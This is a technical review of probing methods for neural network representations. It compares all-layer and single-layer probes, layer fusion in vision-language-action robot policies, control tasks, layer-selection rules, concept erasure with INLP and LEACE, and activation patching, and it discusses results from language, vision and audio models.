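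The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
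| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

The all-layer probe did best in all six models. Its lead over the better of the two single-layer probes stayed between 0.024 and 0.033, although the models range from under 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The middle-layer probe beat the last-layer probe in four of the six models.

Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that the information is distributed across the network. That may be right, but two layers are a small sample of the 29 to 81 that these models have, counting layer 0. Other sweeps of language models have found the best results somewhat above the middle, and a layer there might close part of the gap. Sun and colleagues also used only one strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. Their tests show that this strength was close to the best for the all-layer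 probe, but a single-layer probe has far fewer inputs, and the same penalty may worsen its performance.

The all-layer probe did not need much training data to use whatever the extra layers contribute. When Sun and colleagues cut the training set from 900 examples to 225, the all-layer probe still did at least as well in all six models as the last-layer probe had done with all 900. This held even for Qwen3-4B, whose all-layer probe has 94,720 inputs and so would be expected to need especially large amounts of data.

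The differences are modest in absolute terms. A last-layer probe would also have led to the paper's main finding, that a simple classifier can predict the need for a tool quite well before the model starts to answer. The researchers used the all-layer probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

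In an older study, *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) tried to detect questions that a given passage does not answer, without training a probe. At every layer, they applied the model's own output stage and measured how much the passage helped to predict the words of the question. They report that the sum over all layers separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than any single layer did.

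Kim and colleagues call this usable information, but it is not quite the quantity that Xu and colleagues defined, which can never be negative. Kim and colleagues use the model's fixed output stage instead of choosing from a family of probes, and their totals are often negative. One total was −6.8 for a question that the model answered correctly. The sum also counts the same information again at every layer where it appears. It may well work as a warning signal, but it does not show that the layers hold different information.

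### Lengths and numbers that a model has yet to write

In *How Much is Left?*, the all-layer probe predicted the number of remaining tokens better than every single-layer probe. This is a stricter comparison than the trial on tool calls, because choosing a better layer could not have removed the lead. However, it covers only one model and one set of problems.

A probe with so many inputs might be able to predict lengths from almost anything, so the researchers ran a control on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained two more all-layer probes of the same size on shuffled labels, which meant the vectors no longer matched the true remaining lengths. On the same kind of problems, these probes were off by about 67 tokens on average, hardly better than the 70 tokens from always guessing the median. The probe with the correct labels was off by 34.5, so it does read real information about length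 from the vectors. The control does not show how much of the all-layer probe's lead over single layers comes from complementary information, because a single-layer probe would presumably fail on shuffled labels too.

The sweep is less useful for locating where the length is represented. The error levelled off only in the upper third of Qwen3-4B, whereas an earlier study by Shahout and colleagues found layers 8 to 15 the most informative in the model they used. *How Much is Left?* concludes that the location depends on the set-up. Here the all-layer probe gives a firmer answer about how much a model represents than any of the sweeps give about where it is represented.

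Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B many series of numbers as text and had it predict the next number in each. The model writes a number digit by digit, so the number's size is not fixed until the model places the decimal point or stops. The researchers had it answer each series 100 times and calculated the mean and median of its answers. They then trained probes to predict these figures from the model's vectors at the end of the input, before it had written any digits.

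The probe consists of two small neural networks. The first predicts the number's order of magnitude, such as tens or thousands, and the second predicts its value on that scale. For series between −1 and 1, the mean squared error for the model's average answer was 0.006. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave an error several times larger.

By default, the probe read the last eight of the model's 32 layers, concatenated. Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes on each single layer from 16 to 32. The single layers differed little from each other in predicting the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, but joining several layers clearly improved the prediction. Joining layers also improved the prediction of how widely the 100 answers varied, and the researchers found this information spread fairly evenly over the layers. Information about the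 mean answer was more concentrated, peaking at layer 30.

This is close to a comparison with the best single layer, at least for the upper half of the network. The probe gained from having several layers even where many of them worked about equally well. Each layer may add something different, or the joint probe may only be averaging out the layers' errors.

The probe's design also mattered. On the same vectors, the two-part probe built by Piskorz and colleagues had a squared error 33 percent lower than an ordinary neural network's for the mean and about 42 percent lower for the median. An all-layer probe that fails to beat a one-layer probe may therefore just have an unsuitable design.

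## When adding layers does not help, and how to test fairly

Adding layers can also make predictions worse, and the largest experiment to find this comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by passing vectors from a vision-language model (the backbone) to an action head, a second network that turns them into movements. Developers have made very different choices about which backbone layers the action head reads. GR00T N1 uses the 12th of 24 layers, OpenVLA uses the final layer, and π0 uses all of them. VLA-Adapter reported that using all layers together beat each individual layer tested, but each version was trained only once.

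### Robot control from one layer or many

Liu and colleagues trained every version with three random seeds. They froze three backbones. Cosmos-Reason2-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B have 28 layers each, and ABot-Pretrain, which had already been trained on robot data, has 36. The simulated robots performed tasks from the LIBERO and CALVIN benchmarks, such as opening a drawer or lifting a block. The score was the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

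The researchers first trained a separate action head on each layer. They then compared the best of these with three fusion methods, which combine layers. APT adds a different layer's vectors before each of the action head's 16 blocks and learns how strongly to add them. VLA-Adapter assigns one layer to each of eight attention blocks in the action head. BEHAVIOR gives each of those eight blocks a learned mixture of eight layers. The researchers tried each fusion method with the layers that had done best alone, with evenly spaced layers and with the deepest layers.

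Of the resulting 54 configurations, 47 scored below the best single layer. The table shows the difference from the best single layer in percentage points, averaged over the six pairs of backbone and benchmark.

| Fusion method | Best layers | Evenly spaced layers | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | −2.6 | −6.3 | +1.9 |
| VLA-Adapter | −4.3 | −16.8 | −17.1 |
| BEHAVIOR | −5.0 | −12.2 | −20.6 |

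The sets of best layers always included the best single layer, yet fusion did worse than that layer alone in 17 of those 18 configurations. With VLA-Adapter, only one of the eight blocks has access to the best layer, which may explain its worse results. BEHAVIOR's blocks could learn to ignore the other layers, so its worse results probably come from training. On LIBERO, BEHAVIOR with evenly spaced ABot layers had success rates of 43, 98 and 55 percent with the three seeds, so those layers can support almost perfect control, though only one run achieved it.

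Liu and colleagues partly explain the losses with their theorem that a set of layers holds no more information than its shallowest member. But if the amount of information decided success, layer 1 would always be the best single layer, and the best layers actually ranged from 3 to 31. Fusion also beat the shallowest layer in its set in 28 of the 54 configurations. Both results suggest that success depends on how easily an action head can learn to use the vectors.

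The comparison somewhat favours single layers, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same runs that gave its score. In these results, an average of three runs often has a standard error of about 2 points. If five layers were equally good, the highest of their averages would be about 2.3 points too high. This bias could explain much of the average 4-point loss for the sets of best layers, but not the losses of 12 to 21 points elsewhere in the table.

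Five of the seven exceptions used APT, which changes the action head as well as the number of layers. To separate the two changes, Liu and colleagues gave APT's action head several copies of a single layer for ABot on CALVIN, where APT had its largest lead (20.7 points). Whichever layer they copied, this version beat the standard action head, and with the best layer it also beat all three fused versions of APT. APT's lead there therefore came from the new action head, not the extra layers. The two exceptions that did not use APT had leads of 0.2 points or less.

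Training a robot policy differs from linear probing. The action head is a large transformer that reads the vectors at every position, so it can compute much of what a linear probe would need another layer to supply. The policy also acts repeatedly, so early mistakes can spoil later steps. Because of these differences, the results don't contradict the gains from all-layer probes on images and sound. They do show that extra layers can hinder training more than they help.

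These results also do not support using the final layer, which scored 17.89 points below the best layer on average. The gap was 1.8 points for ABot on LIBERO and 28.7 points for Qwen on CALVIN. The best layer also depended on the task. For Qwen, it was layer 3 on LIBERO and layer 16 on CALVIN.

### Three explanations for a gain

An all-layer probe can beat a single-layer probe for at least three reasons. The layers may hold complementary content, as in the earlier three-bit example, where one layer supplied *a* and the other *bc*. They may hold noisy copies of the same content, so combining them averages out the noise. Or the all-layer probe may be larger or better designed.

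Averaging two layers can make a probe more accurate even when neither layer measures anything that the other does not. Suppose a label is +1 or −1, and each layer gives the probe the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one reading matches the label 84 percent of the time. If the noise in the two layers is independent, the average of the two readings has noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its sign matches the label 92 percent of the time, a gain of 8 points.

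In a real encoder, the "noise" would be other content that varies between inputs and disturbs the prediction. Residual connections carry much of this content from layer to layer, so the noise in one layer is unlikely to be independent of the noise in another. If the noise in the two layers has a correlation of 0.8, averaging the layers raises accuracy only from 84 to 85 percent.

When the gain comes from averaging across layers, a single-layer probe understates how reliably the label can be predicted from the encoder, but it does not miss any particular kind of content. A gain that comes from using a larger probe is not evidence about the other layers.

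In the bioacoustic study by Miron and colleagues, the linear probe for BEATs, one of the audio encoders, had about 38,000 weights when it read the last layer and 1.2 million when it read all layers. The linear comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the layers from that of the extra weights. However, attention probes on transformers also improved when they read all layers, without any extra weights, so probe size does not fully explain the gains.

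A probe's design can matter as much as its size. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares ways of reading the last layer of frozen image encoders. Its method learns several queries, each picking out different patches of the image. With the base-size MAE encoder, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7 percent for a linear probe on the CLS vector to 75.6 percent, still using only the last layer. The number of weights in the probe rose from 0.8 to 1.4 million, but a version with about 200,000 weights still reached 70.3 percent. The improvement must therefore have come largely from reading the patches, as it did for house numbers in the study by Ciernik and colleagues.

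### Redundant layers in an image encoder

*Vertical Fusion* attributes its gains to redundancy between layers rather than diversity, an account close to the averaging explanation. The researchers trained small neural-network probes on the CLS vector of each layer of a 12-layer DINOv2 encoder, using 16 datasets. Depending on the dataset, for 18 to 76 percent of the images that the last-layer probe got wrong, at least one of the probes on the eleven earlier layers gave the right answer.

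These recovery rates are less impressive than they look, because eleven probes have eleven chances to be right. If the probes guessed at random among ten categories, at least one would be right 69 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹¹), and the recovery rates on the four datasets with ten categories were 67 to 76 percent. The 18 percent on ImageNet is better evidence, since random guesses among 1,000 categories would recover only about 1 percent. Even on ImageNet, a fairer baseline than random guessing would be eleven more probes on the last layer, trained with different seeds, because these would also correct some of the errors.

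Part of the evidence for redundancy is a correlation of −0.77 across the datasets between the recovery rate and how much the layers disagree. The paper measures disagreement only on images that both layers get wrong. But the number of categories may affect both quantities. With two categories, two wrong probes must give the same wrong answer, and a guess is more likely to be right than with a thousand. The correlation could therefore arise regardless of what the layers contain.

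The accuracy scores, averaged over all 16 datasets, are more informative.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small probe on the best single layer | 89.5% |
| Weighted combination of the small probes' predictions | 89.7% |
| Large probe on the last layer | 90.7% |
| Large probe on all layers | 91.4% |

Combining the small probes' predictions gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that averaging out independent errors is not the main benefit of adding layers. The same method gained 1.7 points on nine datasets when the researchers combined last-layer probes from three different encoders. Probes on different layers of one encoder seem to make errors too similar for simple averaging to help much.

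Probe size matters more than adding layers. The large probe gained 1.2 points over the best small one while reading only the last layer, and adding the other layers gained another 0.7 points. That 0.7 is also a gain over the best single layer, since the last layer was the best one for small probes on all 16 datasets. About two thirds of the 0.7 comes from two datasets, road signs and aircraft, which gained 4.3 and 4.2 points.

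The two large probes still differ in size, although the paper describes them as comparable. The all-layer probe has twelve times as many inputs and, going by the widths given for its network, about 22 million weights, compared with about 4 million for the last-layer probe. Some of the 0.7 points may therefore be due to size. Complementary content remains a plausible explanation for the results on road signs and aircraft, where small details matter, and the paper's appendix describes neighbouring layers as complementary.

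### A fair comparison

Researchers should compare the all-layer probe with the best single layer, choosing that layer on validation data and scoring it on separate test data. They should also tune settings such as regularisation strength separately for each probe.

To match probe sizes exactly, researchers can fill the all-layer probe's inputs with copies of the best single layer, as Liu and colleagues did with APT. The probe then has the same number of weights but no access to the other layers. If it still does as well as the original all-layer probe, the gain came from the probe. The copies don't let a linear probe compute anything new, though they may change how it trains.

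Random networks provide another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test in which a simple probe on the layers of a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. It recommends comparing each finding with the same analysis of a randomised network and correcting for the number of comparisons.

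For an all-layer probe, the relevant baseline is the gain from adding layers in the random network, because random layers also give the probe many new combinations of the input. A stricter version would keep the best trained layer and replace only the added layers with random ones. If the added trained layers help no more than the random ones, the gain does not depend on anything the encoder learned in those layers.

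Researchers should also repeat the training with several seeds. On LIBERO, APT with Qwen's deepest layers scored 58.6, 75.7 and 72.0 percent in three runs, so a single run could have made fusion look far worse than the best single layer or almost as good. Comparing the probes on the same test examples also helps. Suppose two probes disagree on 60 of 1,000 examples, with the all-layer probe right on 35 and the single-layer probe right on 25. The all-layer probe is 1 percentage point more accurate, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

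Removing one layer at a time and retraining the probe can help distinguish complementary content from redundancy. In the three-bit example, removing layer 1 cuts accuracy from 100 to 75 percent, and removing layer 2 cuts it to 87.5 percent. With twelve noisy copies whose noise is correlated at 0.8, removing any one would lower accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point. This test works better with many layers than with two, because removing one of two independent noisy copies also causes a large drop.

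The test can miss complementary content that two neighbouring layers share, because either can replace the other. Researchers should therefore also remove groups of neighbouring layers. *Vertical Fusion* reports that using only the later half of the layers lowered average accuracy across nine datasets by 0.3 points, while using every second layer lowered it by 0.9 points. On aircraft, using every second layer lowered accuracy from 79.6 to 76.6 percent. The skipped layers included layer 11, which had corrected more of the last layer's errors on that dataset than any other layer. Removing layer 11 alone would show whether it caused most of the drop.

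### Control tasks

A probe may also score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with the kind of control task that Li and Subramani later used, which gives every distinct word a fixed random tag. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

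On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A neural-network probe reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it was 0.1 points more accurate but far more able to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy. Dropout, a common way of limiting a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

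The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of layers. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

Control tasks are harder to interpret for all-layer probes because adding layer 0 makes words easier to identify, so accuracy on the control task may rise even if the probe is no better at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a related problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which made it look less selective than the other probes, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that nothing in the encoder's vectors can help with the control task because its labels are random.

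Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how far a probe can compress the labels instead, and Fayyaz and colleagues later used this kind of score for BERT. Researchers who use it do not have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

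Control tasks are still useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with average leads in AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information besides position. Similar controls would suit all-layer probes, with labels based on whatever shortcut the added layers might make easier.

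### Choosing one layer well

If a single well-chosen layer is enough, we still need a way to find it. For robot policies, testing every layer took Liu and colleagues between 94 and 153 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each pair of backbone and benchmark. They therefore tried a faster score called InfoNCE, which measures how well a small network can match robot actions to a layer's vectors. Given one action and 512 candidate vectors from the layer, the network has to pick the one that belongs to the action. The layer's score is log 512 minus the network's average loss on held-out examples.

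Choosing the layer with the highest InfoNCE score took only 5 to 14 hours per pair. On average, the chosen layer scored 3.71 points below the best one, compared with 17.89 for the deepest layer. Always using layer 16 would have done slightly better, at 3.28 points below. Liu and colleagues could identify layer 16 only after testing every layer, but choosing a layer just past the middle would have led to it, or one close to it, in the two 28-layer backbones. InfoNCE is clearly better than defaulting to the last layer, but these results do not show that it beats a sensible fixed choice.

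The InfoNCE score is a lower bound on the mutual information between a layer and the action. That mutual information can only stay level or fall with depth, but the score rose and fell in much the same way as the robots' success rates. The simplest explanation is that the small network computing the score has limited power, so the score behaves like usable information, which is also what an action head needs.

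In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that chooses a layer without using labels. Their probes predict whether a language model's answer is false, and the best layer was always an intermediate one, though its position varied between models and datasets. Their rule uses each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary locally. To estimate it, they divide each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

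In these models, the intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers, then peaks again near the output, usually at a higher value. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early peak reflects meaning and the late one reflects the wording of the next token. They therefore choose the first peak, unless the dimension climbs steadily past it over the next seven layers. The table compares the probes' average AUROC under different rules for choosing the layer.

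| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

The new rule did about as well on questions as training a probe on every layer and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss, and it did better on summaries, especially for Mistral. A stronger comparison would choose the layer by validation AUROC, because AUROC is the test metric. The rule took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, compared with 30 seconds for validation loss, but the time saved hardly matters because the final probe needs labelled examples anyway.

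Detection also improved for every method tested when Wang and colleagues probed the vector at the end of the first sentence instead of at the end of the whole output. The gains were much larger for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, while Llama often kept writing after it had answered the question, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself.

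## Interventions: does the model use what a probe finds at a layer?

A probe shows only what a researcher's classifier can do with an encoder's vectors, even if it is run on every layer and passes every control. The encoder's later layers may not use that information. Residual connections carry it upwards whether or not later layers use it, so a probe may detect a property many layers after it last affected the output, or even if it never did.

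Researchers intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a property. They can erase the property from a layer to test whether the network needs it there. They can also use activation patching, which copies vectors from the run on one input into the run on another, to test whether those vectors are enough to change the answer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied erasure to the 12-layer BERT. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts with an ordinary linear probe. If w is the direction the probe relies on, scaled to length 1, each vector h becomes

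h′ = h − (h·w)w

This probe can no longer tell the classes apart, but a new one may find the property along another direction. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the edited vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

They erased six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final layer and had BERT predict each word from the edited vector. Without erasure, BERT was right 94 percent of the time because the word was visible in its input. As a control, they removed as many random directions as each erasure had removed.

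| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

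Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which was right 59 percent of the time, yet erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample.

The largest drops are harder to interpret because erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes a method that removes far fewer directions. The paper proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. The method rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes only the directions along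 which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech, it removes 17 directions, compared with 360 for INLP.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, random removal this time hurt word prediction more than erasing the property did for two of the three. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered word prediction to 87 percent, erasing the 45 tags lowered it to 71 percent, and erasing the 12 tags lowered it to 90 percent, while random removal left it at about 94 percent. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original drops suggested.

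### Properties that come back

Elazar and colleagues also erased the 12 tags from one layer at a time, let BERT compute the remaining layers, and trained new probes on those layers. The new probes scored 6 to 13 points below normal after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below normal after an erasure in a higher layer.

Later layers can recover the tags only from information the edit left behind. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so if the vector still identifies the word in some other form, later layers can recompute the tag from it. The researchers also left BERT's special tokens, such as CLS, unedited. When they hid the word from BERT so that its identity could not supply the tag, recovery was much poorer in the lower layers. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers scored between 33 and 42 percent, compared with 32 percent for guessing.

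Erasure often did the most damage at layers other than the ones probes read best. With visible words, probes read the 12 tags with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but erasure hurt word prediction most at layer 11, by 41 points more than the control. With hidden words, erasure hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the tags accurately only in layers near the end.

Elazar and colleagues say the layer-11 result partly contradicts Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who had placed parts of speech early in BERT. I don't think it does, because a tag can become readable early and still matter for predicting the word much later. Erasing the tag at layer 11 also leaves BERT only one layer to compensate, so the effect should be somewhat concentrated near the top.

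### Erasing a property at every layer

The three-bit example shows how an erasure at one layer can miss a property completely. Layer 1 outputs (a, b, c), and layer 2 computes the product bc. If a researcher uses LEACE to erase bc at layer 1, it changes nothing, because the average vector there is (0, 0, 0) both when bc = 1 and when bc = −1. Layer 2 then computes bc as usual, so the erasure would not change the network's answer even if that answer depended entirely on bc.

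Like a low probe score, a harmless erasure at one layer is weak evidence about the whole network. Later layers may make the erased property readable again.

Belrose and colleagues use concept scrubbing, which erases the property from every layer in turn. They fit LEACE to the first layer, run the next layer on the edited vectors, fit LEACE again, and so on. Fitting all the erasures to the unedited model would be unreliable, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce.

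They scrubbed parts of speech from several language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Predicting from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

These models clearly depend on the directions that carry parts of speech, but it is less certain how much they depend on parts of speech themselves. The scrubbed Pythia model did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, so scrubbing must have removed more than grammar. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24, which shows how much the result depends on the method. Belrose and colleagues tested single-layer erasure only on BERT, so they did not measure how much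 single-layer erasure would miss in these models.

### Narrow cuts and wide ones

An erasure can also remove too little within a layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. Removing the single direction a probe had found lowered the networks' performance on parity and one similar task by at most 4.9 percent. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the networks did not use the probed property.

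But a new probe that Jiang trained on the edited vectors was as accurate as the old one. Removing directions until probes failed, or until 100 were gone, reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4 percent. Erasing a single direction without hurting performance is therefore very weak evidence that a network does not use a property.

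*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports erasure experiments on Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction in the second pass left all 42 correct answers unchanged, while removing ten directions left only six unchanged. The paper concludes that the next pass can rebuild what a narrow erasure removes.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of recovery in the encoder of AION-1, a model that combines images of galaxies with measurements of their brightness. The researchers used AION-1 to predict redshift, a proxy for distance. When they erased a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of the encoder's 12 layers, it was readable again one layer later.

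The model uses spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the predictions explained 56 percent of the variance in redshift, down from 93 percent. With no image, they explained 87 percent. Yet removing the attention head from which extent was easiest to read had a negligible effect, because other heads also carried the information.

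Entire layers can be replaceable in this way. Balef and colleagues skipped, repeated or swapped layers in tabular models and often saw performance drop immediately, then recover in later layers. In TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover after changes to the early layers.

However, a small effect doesn't necessarily mean that anything repaired the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already oppose others in the intact model. Suppose one component adds 3 points to an answer's score and another responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The drop understates the first component's contribution, even though no later layer has rebuilt it.

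### Where a change alters the answer

Patching gives a more direct comparison of layers. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. They copied the vector at an object's position from an image with two objects into the same position in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though linear probes decoded the count poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the vectors did not change the answer.

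The CLS token showed a different mismatch. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into CLS in the middle layers, which overrides the patch. The object positions' loss of influence near the end is less surprising, since little or no attention remains to move their content into CLS. Still, a probe sweep across layers at those positions would have picked out the layers with the least influence on the answer.

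A similar gap also appears in a much larger language model. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents its user's expertise. A probe that sorted users into four levels of expertise was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it was right 79 percent of the time. They then added the difference between two dialogues' vectors at one layer and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They measured 0.01 when they added it at layer 8 and 0.86 when they added it at layer 36.

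The test itself produces part of this rise, because a patch at the last layer must score about 1. The score also relies on a last-layer probe, even though expertise is close to unreadable in the upper half of the network. The model's output is better evidence. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. But the study used only 28 synthetic dialogues and one model.

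*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that patching early layers affected a model's comparisons of magnitudes, while patching late layers had no measurable effect despite their clear structure. The early effect was only 2.8 points, and the test patched a single direction, so the late layers may use magnitude in a way the test could not detect.

Probing every layer sometimes gives no guidance on where an intervention will have the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, because the tasks used different vocabulary. Intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

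### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for where language models go wrong when counting letters. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answers were split evenly between 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

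The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to predict the count and tested them on words absent from the training data. At the word's last token, the probes were over 80 percent accurate at most layers in all the models. They could recover the correct count whether or not the model went on to give it.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens reached more than 90 percent accuracy in the early layers, and probes on the word's last token stayed above 80 percent. Accuracy was consistently below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

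Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer but fail to express it. The probes do not quite establish this, because a linear probe trained to count p's may do the counting itself from a vector that encodes the word's spelling, even if the model never counts them.

They used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network, measuring how much more probable the model's eventual answer was than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's feedforward network widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention heads widened it by 9 and its feedforward network by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward network.

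This measurement used about 100 prompts that the models had answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability, without anything acting against the correct one, so these figures don't justify the word "suppression".

Patching provides a separate test. The researchers paired a prompt with an altered version that had a different answer, for example by replacing "apple" with "ada" when asking about the letter a. They ran the altered prompt, copied in one component's output from the original run, and calculated

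restoration = (Δ(patched) − Δ(altered)) / (Δ(original) − Δ(altered))

Here Δ is the model's score for the original prompt's correct count minus the average score of the leading wrong answers. A restoration of 1 means the patch fully restores the original preference, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the model further from that preference.

Information moved from the word and the letter to later positions from the middle layers onwards, but patching any single attention layer restored less than 5 percent. The transfer therefore seems to be spread across many layers. Patching one late attention head in Qwen gave a restoration of about −10 to −15 percent, which supports the idea that some late components work against the correct count.

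In Qwen, the count is easiest to read at the word itself in the early layers. It moves to the answer position through the middle and later layers, and a wrong answer overrides it in the last two. A probe on any one of these layers would miss most of that sequence. Larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern. Datta and colleagues do not report the most direct test of their explanation, which would be to switch off the late components and see whether the model then gives the correct counts.
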